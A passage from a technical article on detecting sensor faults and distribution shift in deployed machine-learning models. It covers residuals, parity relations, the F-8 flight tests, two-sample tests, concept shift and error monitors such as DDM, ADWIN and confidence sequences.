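| One step at a time | b once, then zero | constant at −Tβ |
| Open-loop prediction | constant at b | −Tβ, −2Tβ, −3Tβ and so on |
| Filter with gain h | b, then shrinks by a factor of 1 − h each time | settles at −Tβ/h |

Suppose readings come every 0.06 seconds and the accelerometer reads 0.5 m/s² too high. The one-step residual has a magnitude of only 0.03 m/s, and with h = 0.05 the filter's residual settles at 0.6 m/s. The open-loop residual reaches 5 m/s after ten seconds, but the open-loop prediction also accumulates the accelerometer's noise, so the monitor has to restart it periodically. The filter doesn't need these restarts, but it gradually adjusts to a fault in the velocity sensor, just as the moving average adjusted to the faulty thermometer.

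Some relations are more trustworthy than others. The relation between an aircraft's velocity and acceleration follows from the definition of acceleration. *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* (Lou, Willsky and Verghese, 1983) points out that it holds even when drag is present, because the accelerometer measures the effect of every force. Predicting the acceleration from aerodynamics is less reliable because engineers know the aerodynamic forces only approximately.

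This difference helps to separate a broken sensor from a changed world. Chow also gives a simple model of a vehicle's engine and drag:

v(k+1) = αv(k) + Tu(k)

Here u is the commanded engine force divided by the vehicle's mass, and α is a constant below 1 that represents friction and drag. If the monitor uses this relation and the open-loop comparison of velocity with acceleration, the signatures are as follows.

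| What has changed | Velocity against acceleration | Velocity against engine command |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity sensor is biased | violated | violated |
| Accelerometer is biased | violated | holds |
| Engine delivers less force than commanded | holds | violated |
| Drag has increased | holds | violated |

A change in drag cannot violate the first relation, so a violation indicates a sensor fault. If only the second relation fails, the sensors are probably working, which supports updating the learner's model of the vehicle. These two residuals cannot distinguish a weak engine from increased drag, because the last two rows are the same.

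### Observers, innovations and parity relations

Larger systems need a systematic way to build residuals. The standard linear model is

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + n(k)

where x is the system's state, such as its position and speed, u is the commands, y is the sensor readings, and w and n are noise. The matrices A, B and C describe how the state evolves, how commands affect it and what the sensors measure. An observer estimates the state, which nobody measures directly, by repeating three steps:

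1. Predict the next state from the current estimate and the commands: x̂⁻(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k).
2. Subtract the predicted readings from the actual ones: r(k+1) = y(k+1) − C x̂⁻(k+1).
3. Correct the estimate by a multiple of this residual: x̂(k+1) = x̂⁻(k+1) + K r(k+1).

A Kalman filter is an observer whose gain K minimises the average squared error of the estimate, given the noise levels. If the model is correct, nothing has failed and the filter's residuals (called innovations) are Gaussian, they average zero and are independent over time, so they suit tests such as CUSUM that assume independent data.

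A fault adds a predictable pattern to the innovations. Chow (1976), in *Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection*, writes them as

r(k) = r₀(k) + G(k; θ) ν

where r₀ is the innovation without a fault, θ is the time of the fault and ν its size. The matrix G is the fault's signature over time, which the designer can calculate in advance. The generalised likelihood ratio test fits the signature of each type of fault to recent innovations. Picking the best fit may not isolate the fault reliably, so this thesis also defines a cross-detection probability, the chance that a detector for one type of fault raises an alarm when another type has occurred.

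In 1975 simulations of NASA's F-8 aircraft, sensor faults were hard to tell from real changes in the aircraft's motion. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, Bueno, Chow and colleagues expected a sudden jump in the aircraft's state to be hard to distinguish from a lasting sensor bias of similar size. Their first results with all the detectors running together seemed to confirm this. The aircraft takes time to settle after a jump, so for a while both events shift the readings persistently.

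Another approach, which Willsky (1984), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, describes, runs several Kalman filters side by side. Each filter assumes a different explanation, such as normal operation, a biased sensor or a new flight condition. If f_i is the density that filter i predicted for the new reading, the probability of its explanation becomes

p_i(k+1) = p_i(k) f_i / Σ_j p_j(k) f_j

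These probabilities can fall so low that a filter cannot respond when its explanation becomes true, so designers set a floor, typically between 0.001 and 0.00001. The method can choose only from the explanations on its list, and Willsky cites a proof that it converges on the one whose model is closest to the real system. If the system enters a regime that nobody listed, the closest model might be the one with a broken sensor, and the method could mistake the new regime for a sensor fault.

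Parity relations use the same linear model without estimating the state. With the effect of the commands subtracted, p + 1 successive readings depend only on the state at the start of the window, through the stacked matrices C, CA, …, CA^p. The designer looks for weights ω such that

ω [C; CA; …; CA^p] = 0

The weighted sum of the readings is then zero for every possible state, apart from noise. For the three thermometers, C is a column of ones and p can be 0. Two independent relations are r₁ = y₁ − y₂ and r₂ = y₂ − y₃. A fault in thermometer 1 moves the pair (r₁, r₂) along the direction (1, 0), a fault in 2 along (−1, 1), and a fault in 3 along (0, −1). The readings 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 give (−0.1, −3.9), which lies almost exactly along the direction for thermometer 3.

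Parity relations and observers use much the same information. Sheikhi and colleagues cite a classical result that a parity relation is equivalent to an observer whose initial error falls to zero after a fixed number of steps.

### When faults can be detected and told apart

A fault is detectable only if it can produce readings that a healthy system could not. Suppose y = Hx + Ff, where x is everything unknown but harmless, such as the room's temperature, and f is the size of the fault. Without noise, the fault is detectable if

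rank [H F] > rank H

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its columns. For the three thermometers, H = (1, 1, 1)ᵀ. A fault in thermometer 3 has F = (0, 0, 1)ᵀ, which adds a direction, so the fault is detectable. A fault common to all three has F = (1, 1, 1)ᵀ, which adds no direction, so it can't be distinguished from a warmer room. Sheikhi and colleagues give a version of this condition for systems that change over time. Its matrices contain a time-shift operator, and the condition uses the highest rank the matrices reach for any value of that operator.

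Isolation is a stricter requirement. To separate fault i from fault j, the designer can treat fault j as another harmless unknown and ask whether fault i still adds a direction:

rank [H F_i F_j] > rank [H F_j]

With three thermometers, the ranks for any pair of faults are 3 and 2, so the faults can be distinguished. With two thermometers, both ranks are 2, and the faults can't be distinguished. These conditions ignore noise, so a fault that satisfies both may still be too small to detect in practice.

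Different kinds of components can provide the same redundancy as identical ones. Chow's 1980 thesis analyzes a system with one actuator and two different sensors, which has three parity relations. Each component appears in two of them, so the signature table has the same form as the one for three thermometers. In a variant with two actuators, both actuators appear in all three relations, so a table that records only whether each relation is violated or holds cannot distinguish them. The signs of the residuals can, because two of the residuals move in the same direction if actuator 1 delivers too little force and in opposite directions if actuator 2 does.

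In the system with one actuator, a fault in the second sensor violates one relation immediately and another only at the next reading. A monitor that decides before that reading may wrongly identify the actuator as faulty. Waiting for the reading avoids this error but delays the diagnosis.

### The F-8 flight tests

*A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), by Alan Willsky, appeared in *Automatica* in 1976. It reviews methods including filters designed to respond to particular failures, statistical tests on innovations, and models that treat failures as random jumps. It also discusses the trade-off between complexity and performance. Engineers at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory considered such methods for the F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire, a NASA research jet that relied on computers and sensors for control. They concluded that none accounted well enough for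 model errors and that some needed too much computing for the aircraft.

Their method used two sensors of each kind, where voting would need three. *Reliable dual-redundant sensor failure detection and identification* reports that an earlier version worked on a simulator and on telemetry into which the researchers had inserted faults. *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) reports results from flight tests between September 1979 and July 1981.

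The method compared the two sensors in each pair to detect a fault, then used physics to identify which one had failed. For example, it checked the gyroscopes that measure rotation rates against changes in the aircraft's measured attitude. It checked some accelerometers against changes in airspeed and others against calculated aerodynamic forces. These calculations had to be accurate only for the short time between detecting the fault and identifying the failed sensor.

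In its simplest form, the isolation test adds up evidence that a suspected sensor has a bias of a chosen size μ. If γ is the difference between its reading and the physical prediction, each observation contributes

μ(γ − μ/2 − E) / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and E is the largest error the designers expect in the prediction. The monitor declares the sensor failed when the total reaches 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. This threshold corresponds to a chance of misclassification of 1 in 10,000.

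Without E, this is the log-likelihood ratio. Including E means that a residual counts as evidence of a fault only if it exceeds μ/2 + E. Suppose μ and σ are both 1 and the sensor has a bias of exactly 1. The total then takes an average of about 18 observations to reach the threshold if E is 0, and 46 if E is 0.3. If E is 0.5, the evidence has no upward trend, and only noise can take the total to the threshold.

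The flight results show the same effect. The table gives average isolation times in near-level flight for biases 1.5 times the size the engineers defined as a failure.

| Sensor | Seconds to isolate |
|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.3 |
| Roll rate gyroscope | 0.5 |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 0.5 |
| Pitch or yaw rate gyroscope | 0.9 |
| Normal (vertical-axis) accelerometer | 6.5 |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 7.3 |

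The last two took longest because the monitor checked them against airspeed. A gust changes airspeed in a way the accelerometers do not predict, so the allowance E had to include a severe wind shear. In these cases the monitor had to wait several seconds to tell a broken accelerometer from a change in the air. Deckert suggests reducing E when the monitor's estimate of turbulence is low.

The method also detected two real failures. When an electrical contact opened in one of the angle-of-attack vanes, the method flagged that vane as failed 24 seconds before the aircraft's existing software detected a fault in the pair. The existing software could not have identified which vane was faulty. In the other case, a computer failure sent all the readings from one set of sensors to their negative limits, and the method flagged them all as failed within 1.3 seconds. It ran in parallel with the existing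 software throughout the tests and had no influence on the aircraft's controls, so the flights did not test the consequences of a wrong decision.

The method had most trouble with a bias in the normal accelerometer during tight turns. After extensive analysis, the engineers attributed this to an error of −0.05 in both Mach meters, which drew air through the same pressure openings. Like the three thermometers that move together, the meters agreed with each other, so comparing them did not reveal the error. The engineers needed knowledge of the shared openings and a separate physical relation to find the cause. When they removed the suspected error from the recorded data and ran the program again, it isolated the accelerometer faults very well.

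Some faults were visible only at certain moments. A gyroscope that reported half the true pitch rate looked normal whenever the aircraft was not pitching. In one test, the monitor detected the fault during a manoeuvre, lost it when the pitching stopped, and isolated it during the next manoeuvre. In active fault diagnosis, engineers choose commands that make such faults visible.

### Why model error forces thresholds up

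Lou and colleagues explain that model error does more harm in fault detection than in ordinary control. A controller is designed to keep errors small, but a fault detector amplifies errors that look like faults, including those caused by mistakes in the model.

Suppose one temperature sensor should read α times another, where α is between 0.9 and 1.1. If the designer assumes α = 1, the residual can reach 1 degree when the second sensor reads 10 degrees, and 5 degrees when it reads 50, even if both sensors work. A fixed threshold must be at least 5 degrees to avoid false alarms over this range, so it would usually miss a bias of 4 degrees. A threshold that rises with the reading would help, but only if the designer knows how the error grows.

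Raising the threshold quickly reduces false alarms. For the F-8 simulations, Bueno and colleagues calculated a false-alarm probability of 8.2% per test at a threshold of 5, 0.7% at 10 and 0.09% at 14. But small faults took longer to detect at higher thresholds, and at 14 the smallest sensor biases became very hard to detect with a window of 30 observations. The calculated probabilities account only for random noise, and a persistent model error would not average out.

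It is therefore better to choose residuals that are less sensitive to model error in the first place. Chow and Willsky took this approach in *Analytic redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1982). As Lou and colleagues describe it, the designer specifies a set of plausible models and solves

min over ω, max over models, E[r²]

with the length of ω fixed at 1 so that the weights cannot all be zero. The result is the parity relation whose residual stays smallest in the worst plausible case when nothing has failed. The calculation is difficult, and the designer has to repeat it for each operating condition and each additional relation.

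Lou and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative. Under each plausible model, readings from a healthy system lie in a set of directions. Their method finds the directions closest to perpendicular to all of these sets, each of which defines a relation among the readings. One singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, ranks these relations from most to least reliable. A monitor can then discard the unreliable ones instead of raising the threshold for all of them.

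An unexpected model error can make a relation much less useful, as happened with the F-8's altimeters. The engineers had expected that comparing altitude with vertical acceleration would be their best test of the normal accelerometer in shallow turns. In flight, the altimeters lagged and stuck by 10 to 30 metres, so the engineers had to increase the error allowance so much that the comparison became one of their weakest tests.

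### Nonlinear systems and learned models

Real machines are rarely linear, and often nobody can list the plausible models. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a method that uses recordings of the system working normally to measure the linear model's error. Among filters that ignore the unknown state and respond to the fault, it picks the one whose residual has the least energy on the recordings, either on average or in the worst experiment. The recordings can come from the real machine or a detailed simulator, and the calculation reduces to a series of quadratic programs, which standard software solves efficiently. Researchers have applied variants to power grids and automated vehicles.

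This method keeps the physical model and learns only the size of the model's errors. Statistical theory can then bound the error in experiments that were not recorded, but such bounds usually require the new conditions to resemble the recorded ones, and after a change of regime they may not.

Other methods handle nonlinear systems more directly. Nonlinear observers replace the matrices with nonlinear equations. Set-based methods calculate the range of readings that a healthy system could produce and raise an alarm when a reading falls outside it. They apply to many nonlinear systems, but they need more computation while the system runs and become impractical for large systems.

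Fully data-driven methods start without a physical model. Some first identify a model from recorded inputs and outputs and then build residuals as before, while others construct the filter or a classifier directly from the data. Principal component analysis, a simple example, finds the directions in which healthy readings vary most and treats the remaining variation as the residual. For three thermometers in a room whose temperature varies, the main direction would be the readings rising and falling together, and the residual would contain the differences between them.

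If the temperature had hardly changed during the recording, the data would not show that the thermometers move together. The main direction would depend on noise, and a later warming of the whole room could look like a fault. Insufficient excitation can therefore affect the detector as well as the controller.

Even with varied data, a learned relation may hold only under the recorded conditions. Suppose a thermometer near a window reads 2 degrees lower than the others all winter. A model trained on winter data treats this gap as normal. In summer the gap disappears and the residual is 2 degrees, although every thermometer works. A violation of a learned relation might therefore mean either a broken sensor or a new regime, the ambiguity the residual was supposed to resolve. A violation of the relation between velocity and acceleration points more clearly to a broken sensor, because that relation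 still holds when conditions change.

A learned model also makes it harder to determine in advance which faults the monitor can detect. The rank conditions require matrices that describe how the state and each fault affect the readings, and recordings of normal operation contain little information about the effects of faults. The recordings may also contain faults themselves. If thermometer 3 read 4 degrees too high during training, the model would learn the error as normal. When someone replaced it with a good thermometer, the residuals would indicate that the new one was faulty.

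A frozen copy of the reference model would reveal a slowly drifting sensor, but it would also raise an alarm every summer. Letting the model keep learning removes the summer alarm but hides the drift, just as a moving average can hide the slow decline of a self-updating classifier.

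## Testing whether a model's inputs and outputs have shifted

Many deployed models have no physical law to check their data against, but an operator can compare recent data with a reference sample from a period when the model worked, often the training data. A two-sample test calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. The monitor raises an alarm when this probability, the p-value, falls below a chosen level such as 5% or 1%. Unlike CUSUM, most of these tests need no formula for the old or the new distribution, but they can't run until a window of recent data has filled.

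### Four ways to compare two samples

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. Let F_p(z) be the share of reference values at or below z, and F_q(z) the same share for recent values. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

If 40% of patients used to be under 60 and only 30% are now, the KS statistic D is at least 0.10. With n values in each sample, D is significant at the 5% level above about 1.36√(2/n), which is 0.19 for 100 values and 0.06 for 1,000. The test works for a distribution of any shape, but it ignores relations between features. If two blood measurements used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, each may keep the same distribution, and KS tests on them will not detect the change.

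Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between two records x and x′, such as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ)

This is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. The statistic is

MMD² = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the recent data) − 2 × (average k between the two)

If nothing has changed, records are on average as similar between samples as within them, and the expected value is zero. To obtain a p-value, the monitor repeatedly shuffles the records between the two samples and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the original. With this kernel, MMD can in principle detect any difference in the joint distribution, including a changed correlation, but its power depends on σ and falls as the number of features grows. Because MMD compares every pair of records,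 doubling the sample sizes quadruples the computation.

A third method trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half the data for training and half for testing. If the distributions are the same, the classifier should get about 50% of the test half right. With 200 test records, 115 correct answers would be significant at the 5% level. The operator can also look at the records the classifier most confidently labels as new.

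The fourth method tests the deployed model's own outputs. The monitor can run a KS test on the probability the model gives to each class, or count the predicted classes and calculate

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

where O is the number of predictions of a class in one sample, and E is the number expected if both samples had the same proportions.

The reasoning behind this method comes from label shift. In the first section's example, 60% of patients who will deteriorate show the fever pattern, against 10% of the others. Suppose a model flags everyone who has it. If a share π of the ward will deteriorate, the model flags 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.5π of all patients, which is 12.5% of the ward when π is 5% and 17.5% when π is 15%. Label shift leaves the 60% and the 10% unchanged, so any change in π changes the share flagged, and the operator can solve for the new π. This fails only if the model flags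 both groups equally often. With more classes, the equivalent condition is that the model's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each answer for each true class, is invertible.

A test of a model's outputs cannot detect a change in information the model doesn't use. This avoids many alarms about harmless changes, but some of the unused information may have become important.

### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

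In *Failing Loudly*, the best-known comparison of these methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The alterations included noise, rotation, the removal of images from one class, and adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes chosen to make a classifier fail. They varied the strength of the shift, the share of images affected and the number of images available to the test. All tests used the 5% significance level. Where a method ran several tests at once, they divided that level by the number of tests, which is known as a Bonferroni correction.

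| Share of simulated shifts detected (%) | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| KS on the model's class probabilities | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Chi-squared on the model's predicted classes | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Classifier for old and new images | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28 | 55 | not run |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 43 | 61 | not run |

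Rabanser and colleagues found that Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests on the class probabilities did best overall, although many of the shifts were not label shifts. They were also surprised that many separate KS tests did about as well as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), despite the heavy correction for multiple testing.

The averages depend on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate. With 1,000 images, the best method detected faint noise 10% of the time, the removal of images from one class 40% of the time, and some combined shifts every time. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were detected 54% of the time, compared with 84% for shifts that affected all of them.

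*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of this result. It reproduced the published rates for three of the KS and MMD variants with average errors of 3 to 5 percentage points. It did not repeat the output-based tests, but one of its results helps to explain why they did well. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images, KS tests on pixels detected none of the adversarial shifts and MMD detected 7%, while the output-based test in *Failing Loudly* had detected 83% across both collections. Adversarial changes barely alter the pixels but have a large effect on the model's outputs.

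The finding that separate KS tests do about as well as MMD did not hold on a much larger data set. Pullu and colleagues took a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, added an artificial label column, and partway through changed the rule that generated the labels. The KS tests raised an alarm in every window, before and after the change. Two columns of ID numbers differed between the reference and recent samples, probably because the samples came from different parts of the table. D for those columns was about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the real change. Standard MMD did little better, raising alarms in 98% of unchanged windows.

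A faster approximation of MMD worked much better after the researchers set its threshold using 29 unchanged windows. It detected 80% of the windows with a strong change and raised false alarms in 3% of the others. The researchers had also used some of those other windows to set the threshold, so the 3% slightly understates the false alarm rate. The method detected no changes that altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels. The sampling and the threshold therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of statistic.

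Detection also depends on window size. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Some window tests detected this shift reliably from 16 images, while others needed more. Methods that judged each image separately did poorly. At a threshold that caught 95% of the new images, they also flagged 83% to 88% of the old ones. The window tests may look better than they are, because the researchers measured detection rates only on shifted windows, where a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

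### When the correct answers change but the inputs do not

Suppose a change in medical practice alters which patients deteriorate, but the patients and their readings look the same as before. This is pure concept shift, and no test on the inputs can detect it. Let δ be the total variation distance between old and new windows of inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. An alarm is one such event, so

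|P(alarm after the change) − P(alarm before the change)| ≤ δ

In pure concept shift, δ is zero, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm in 1% of windows after the change, as it did before. Testing a fixed model's outputs does not help, because the model calculates them from the same inputs.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for monitors that combine a model's predicted errors. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 images, such a monitor scored 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500, which is chance, when only the labels changed. The score is the probability that the monitor ranks a random shifted sample above a random unshifted one. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) changed only the outcomes in a data set of 1.37 million loans, and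 the readings of all four label-free monitors did not change at all. These results confirm that the software behaves as the theory requires, but they were certain in advance because the monitors never read the labels.

How often this matters depends on how often concept shift occurs without any change in the inputs. Fraud is a plausible case because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, attackers can change their methods while imitating the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. In other cases, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, the same event changes both the inputs and their relationship to the outcome. An input test could have detected the change in hospital patients and prompted someone to check whether the same signs still carried the same risk.

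Pullu and colleagues used five families of simulated streams in which the distribution of inputs stayed fixed. Tests on single features missed the changes in four families, and an artefact made the change visible in the fifth. MMD and some other multivariate tests detected the changes in all five. These detections don't contradict the bound, because the data included the correct label as an extra column, which a deployed system often lacks.

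Some methods focus on the inputs most likely to affect the model. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) counts how many records fall in the region where a classifier is uncertain. On ten data sets, this produced significantly fewer false alarms than monitoring the features. Because the count depends only on the inputs and the model, it cannot detect pure concept shift either.

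### Many features, large samples and fixed thresholds

Testing 100 independent features every day at the 1% level produces at least one false alarm on 63% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so the average run length is only 1.6 days. A Bonferroni correction tests each feature at the 0.01% level instead, which limits false alarms to at most 1% of days. But the gap D then has to be 37% larger to count as significant, and detecting a given gap takes nearly twice as many records. The correction also works for correlated features, but is then stricter than necessary.

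A large enough sample causes a different problem, because the test then detects differences too small to matter. The table assumes that patients' ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 18 years.

| Records in each sample | Smallest significant D at the 5% level | Equivalent shift in average age |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 9 years |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 1 month |

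Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, found this pattern in sales forecasting. The largest of their three data sets covered 270 million possible combinations of product and location, of which about 5% were in use. Features and predictions had shifted significantly, but the forecasts were as accurate as before. One solution is to raise an alarm only when D is both significant and larger than a preset tolerance.

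A tolerance without a significance test fails in the opposite way, when samples are small. Many companies use the population stability index, which divides a feature into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i)

where p_i and q_i are the old and new shares in bin i. A common rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2. With ten bins, a large reference sample and only 50 recent records, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9/50, or 0.18. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran monitors for 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. With 50 records a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on 12 days, and with 300 or more it raised none.

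Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms from KS and MMD, but the paper's tables give identical counts with and without it. The uncorrected KS counts are also suspiciously low, at less than half a day of false alarms in 30 days. Testing 14 independent features separately at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days, so the software may already have applied a correction.

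The choice of reference sample also affects what counts as a change. In Solozobov's 11 years of loan data, ordinary economic and demographic change eventually kept the combined alarm score at its maximum. A recent reference avoids this, but it can hide gradual change. In an example from *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026), an average rises steadily from 0 to 10, but a monitor that compares the first half of the window with the second finds a difference of only about 5.

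### Tracing an alert to its cause

An alert shows that two samples differ, and someone then has to find out why. The pattern of changes across features and groups gives some evidence about the cause, as fault signatures do in control engineering.

| Possible cause | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Features from one source change suddenly, often with missing or repeated values | Compare raw data with processed features, and the date with the log of software releases |
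| New population | Many features change together, mostly at one site or in one group | Repeat the test within each site or group |
| Season or time of day | The same change happened in the previous cycle | Compare with the same period last year or the same weekday |
| Sampling artefact | Identification numbers, dates or row positions account for most of the difference | Remove those columns and draw both samples in the same way |

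Suppose the average age on a ward rises from 60 to 64. If a quarter of patients now come from a newly acquired practice and average 76, while the rest still average 60, the new patients explain the whole rise. If the average instead falls to 57 because 5% of the ages are zero, a program is probably recording missing ages as zero. The classifier trained to tell old records from new ones would quickly pick out the zeros.

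Rabanser and colleagues traced one unexpected alert in this way. Their tests detected a shift between MNIST's own training and test images, which should have been alike. The classifier's most confident examples included many sixes, and the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right. The difference was real but did not harm the model. Pullu and colleagues had an alert with a less obvious cause. All their tests flagged one window before the artificial change, which they attribute to daytime traffic patterns.

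These checks cannot always separate the causes of a shift. For example, a new clinic with a badly calibrated thermometer would introduce both a new population and faulty readings. Checking whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has also changed requires labels. With labels, the SHIFT framework in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) can trace a drop in accuracy to changes in inputs or in outcomes.

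There is little measured evidence on how common each cause is. The closest evidence is the Google review of pipeline breakdowns from the first section, which Papasian and Underwood presented in *How ML Breaks* (2020). Slides by McGlohon (2021) attribute 30% of the breakdowns to problems inherent to machine learning and 40% to problems inherent to distributed systems. These percentages do not apply to drift alerts, which include harmless seasonal changes and false alarms that would not appear in a review of breakdowns. To estimate the shares for alerts, operators would have to record the confirmed cause of each one, including alerts that revealed no problem.

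### Whether monitoring inputs is still worthwhile

The main argument for monitoring inputs is that labels may arrive too late. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. A broken data feed can do a lot of damage in that time, and an input test might detect it within a day. Input tests are also well suited to such faults because they often change a feature's distribution sharply.

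Gower-Winter and colleagues are more sceptical. On 11 data streams, ordinary models that retrained without a detector often did better than models that retrained after an alarm. They also argue that detectors which raise more alarms may improve accuracy because the model retrains more often, so better accuracy does not prove the alarms were right. This is a good reason not to use a drift alarm as the only trigger for retraining. But in their experiments each label arrived straight after the prediction, so the results are weak evidence about a bank that has to wait a year for its labels.

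A rough calculation supports treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. Suppose a harmful change happens once a year, a daily test has an 80% chance of detecting it on the first day, and the false-alarm rate is 1% a day. An alarm then has about an 18% chance of marking the first day of a real change. Under the retraining rule from the first section, immediate retraining would be worthwhile only if a stale model cost more than about 5.6 times as much as retraining. A ten-minute check of the data feed is worthwhile even if a stale model costs much less than that, and it also avoids training the model on faulty data.

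The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works, because concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged. Operators who can get labels quickly should also monitor errors directly. If labels are expensive, an input test can help them choose which records to label first. Rabanser and colleagues labelled the records that their classifier most confidently identified as new, and needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the total sample to judge whether a shift was harmful. Because these records are the most unusual, the model's error may be much higher on them than on the rest.

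## Testing whether a model's errors have increased

When correct answers eventually arrive, an operator can monitor the model's errors directly instead of inferring harm from its inputs. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, not on whether it is covariate shift or label shift.

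In one of their simulations, a classifier separates two overlapping classes, the first of which makes up 25% of the original data. The classifier misclassifies about 33% of the first class and 6% of the second, so its overall error is about 13%. The error doubles to 26% if the first class grows to 75% of the data, and falls to 9% if that class shrinks to 10%. Both changes are label shifts, but only the first calls for action, because it increases the error.

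How bad a change looks is also a poor guide to how much it raises a model's error. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on several corrupted versions. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently raised the error by more than their tolerance of 10 percentage points, although this was arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye.

### DDM and ADWIN

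Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced an early error monitor, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After i predictions, let p be the share that were wrong and s = √(p(1 − p)/i) its standard deviation. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when

p + s ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

and declares a change when the 2 becomes a 3. It then trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning.

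In a simulated stream where the correct labels reversed, DDM cut a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9%. A simpler model on the same stream improved only from 12.6% to 11.5%. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree had an error of 19.9% in the last week of data with DDM, 23.5% when trained on all the earlier data, and 24.7% when trained on only the last year of it. Gama and colleagues report that DDM matched the best possible choice of training period on the last day, but that day had only 48 examples.

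"Learning with Drift Detection" describes DDM's two thresholds as 95% and 99% confidence levels. These levels apply to a single check, but DDM checks after every example, so they do not give the false-alarm rate over a long stream.

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length automatically. ADWIN considers the ways to split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. It discards the older part if the two average errors differ by more than

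√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

ADWIN's window grows while the error is stable and shrinks after a change, so the designer does not have to guess how fast the regime will change. The probability of a false alarm is proven to be at most δ at each step, but not over the system's whole life.

### Confidence sequences

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It relies on confidence sequences, which differ from ordinary confidence intervals in one respect. For an ordinary 95% interval C_t around an unknown quantity θ,

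for every t: P(θ is in C_t) ≥ 95%

For a confidence sequence,

P(θ is in C_t for every t) ≥ 95%

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a confidence sequence differs from an ordinary confidence interval by putting "for every t" inside the probability. Each time an operator recalculates an ordinary interval after a prediction, it has another chance to exclude the true value. If this continues forever, the interval is certain to exclude it at some point. In a confidence sequence, the 5% chance of error covers all the checks together, so the operator can look after every prediction, stop at any moment, or continue past the planned end without weakening the guarantee.

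A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs one that stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval while the sample grows 100,000-fold. For an error rate, a simpler formula from the same paper gives a margin of 6.5 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 2.1 after 10,000.

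Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has three steps:

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the model's original error from a labelled reference sample.
2. As labels arrive, update a lower confidence sequence L_t for the average error since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The proof requires independent observations and a bounded measure of error, but the data can change in any way. Labels may arrive late or in batches, but waiting for them delays detection.

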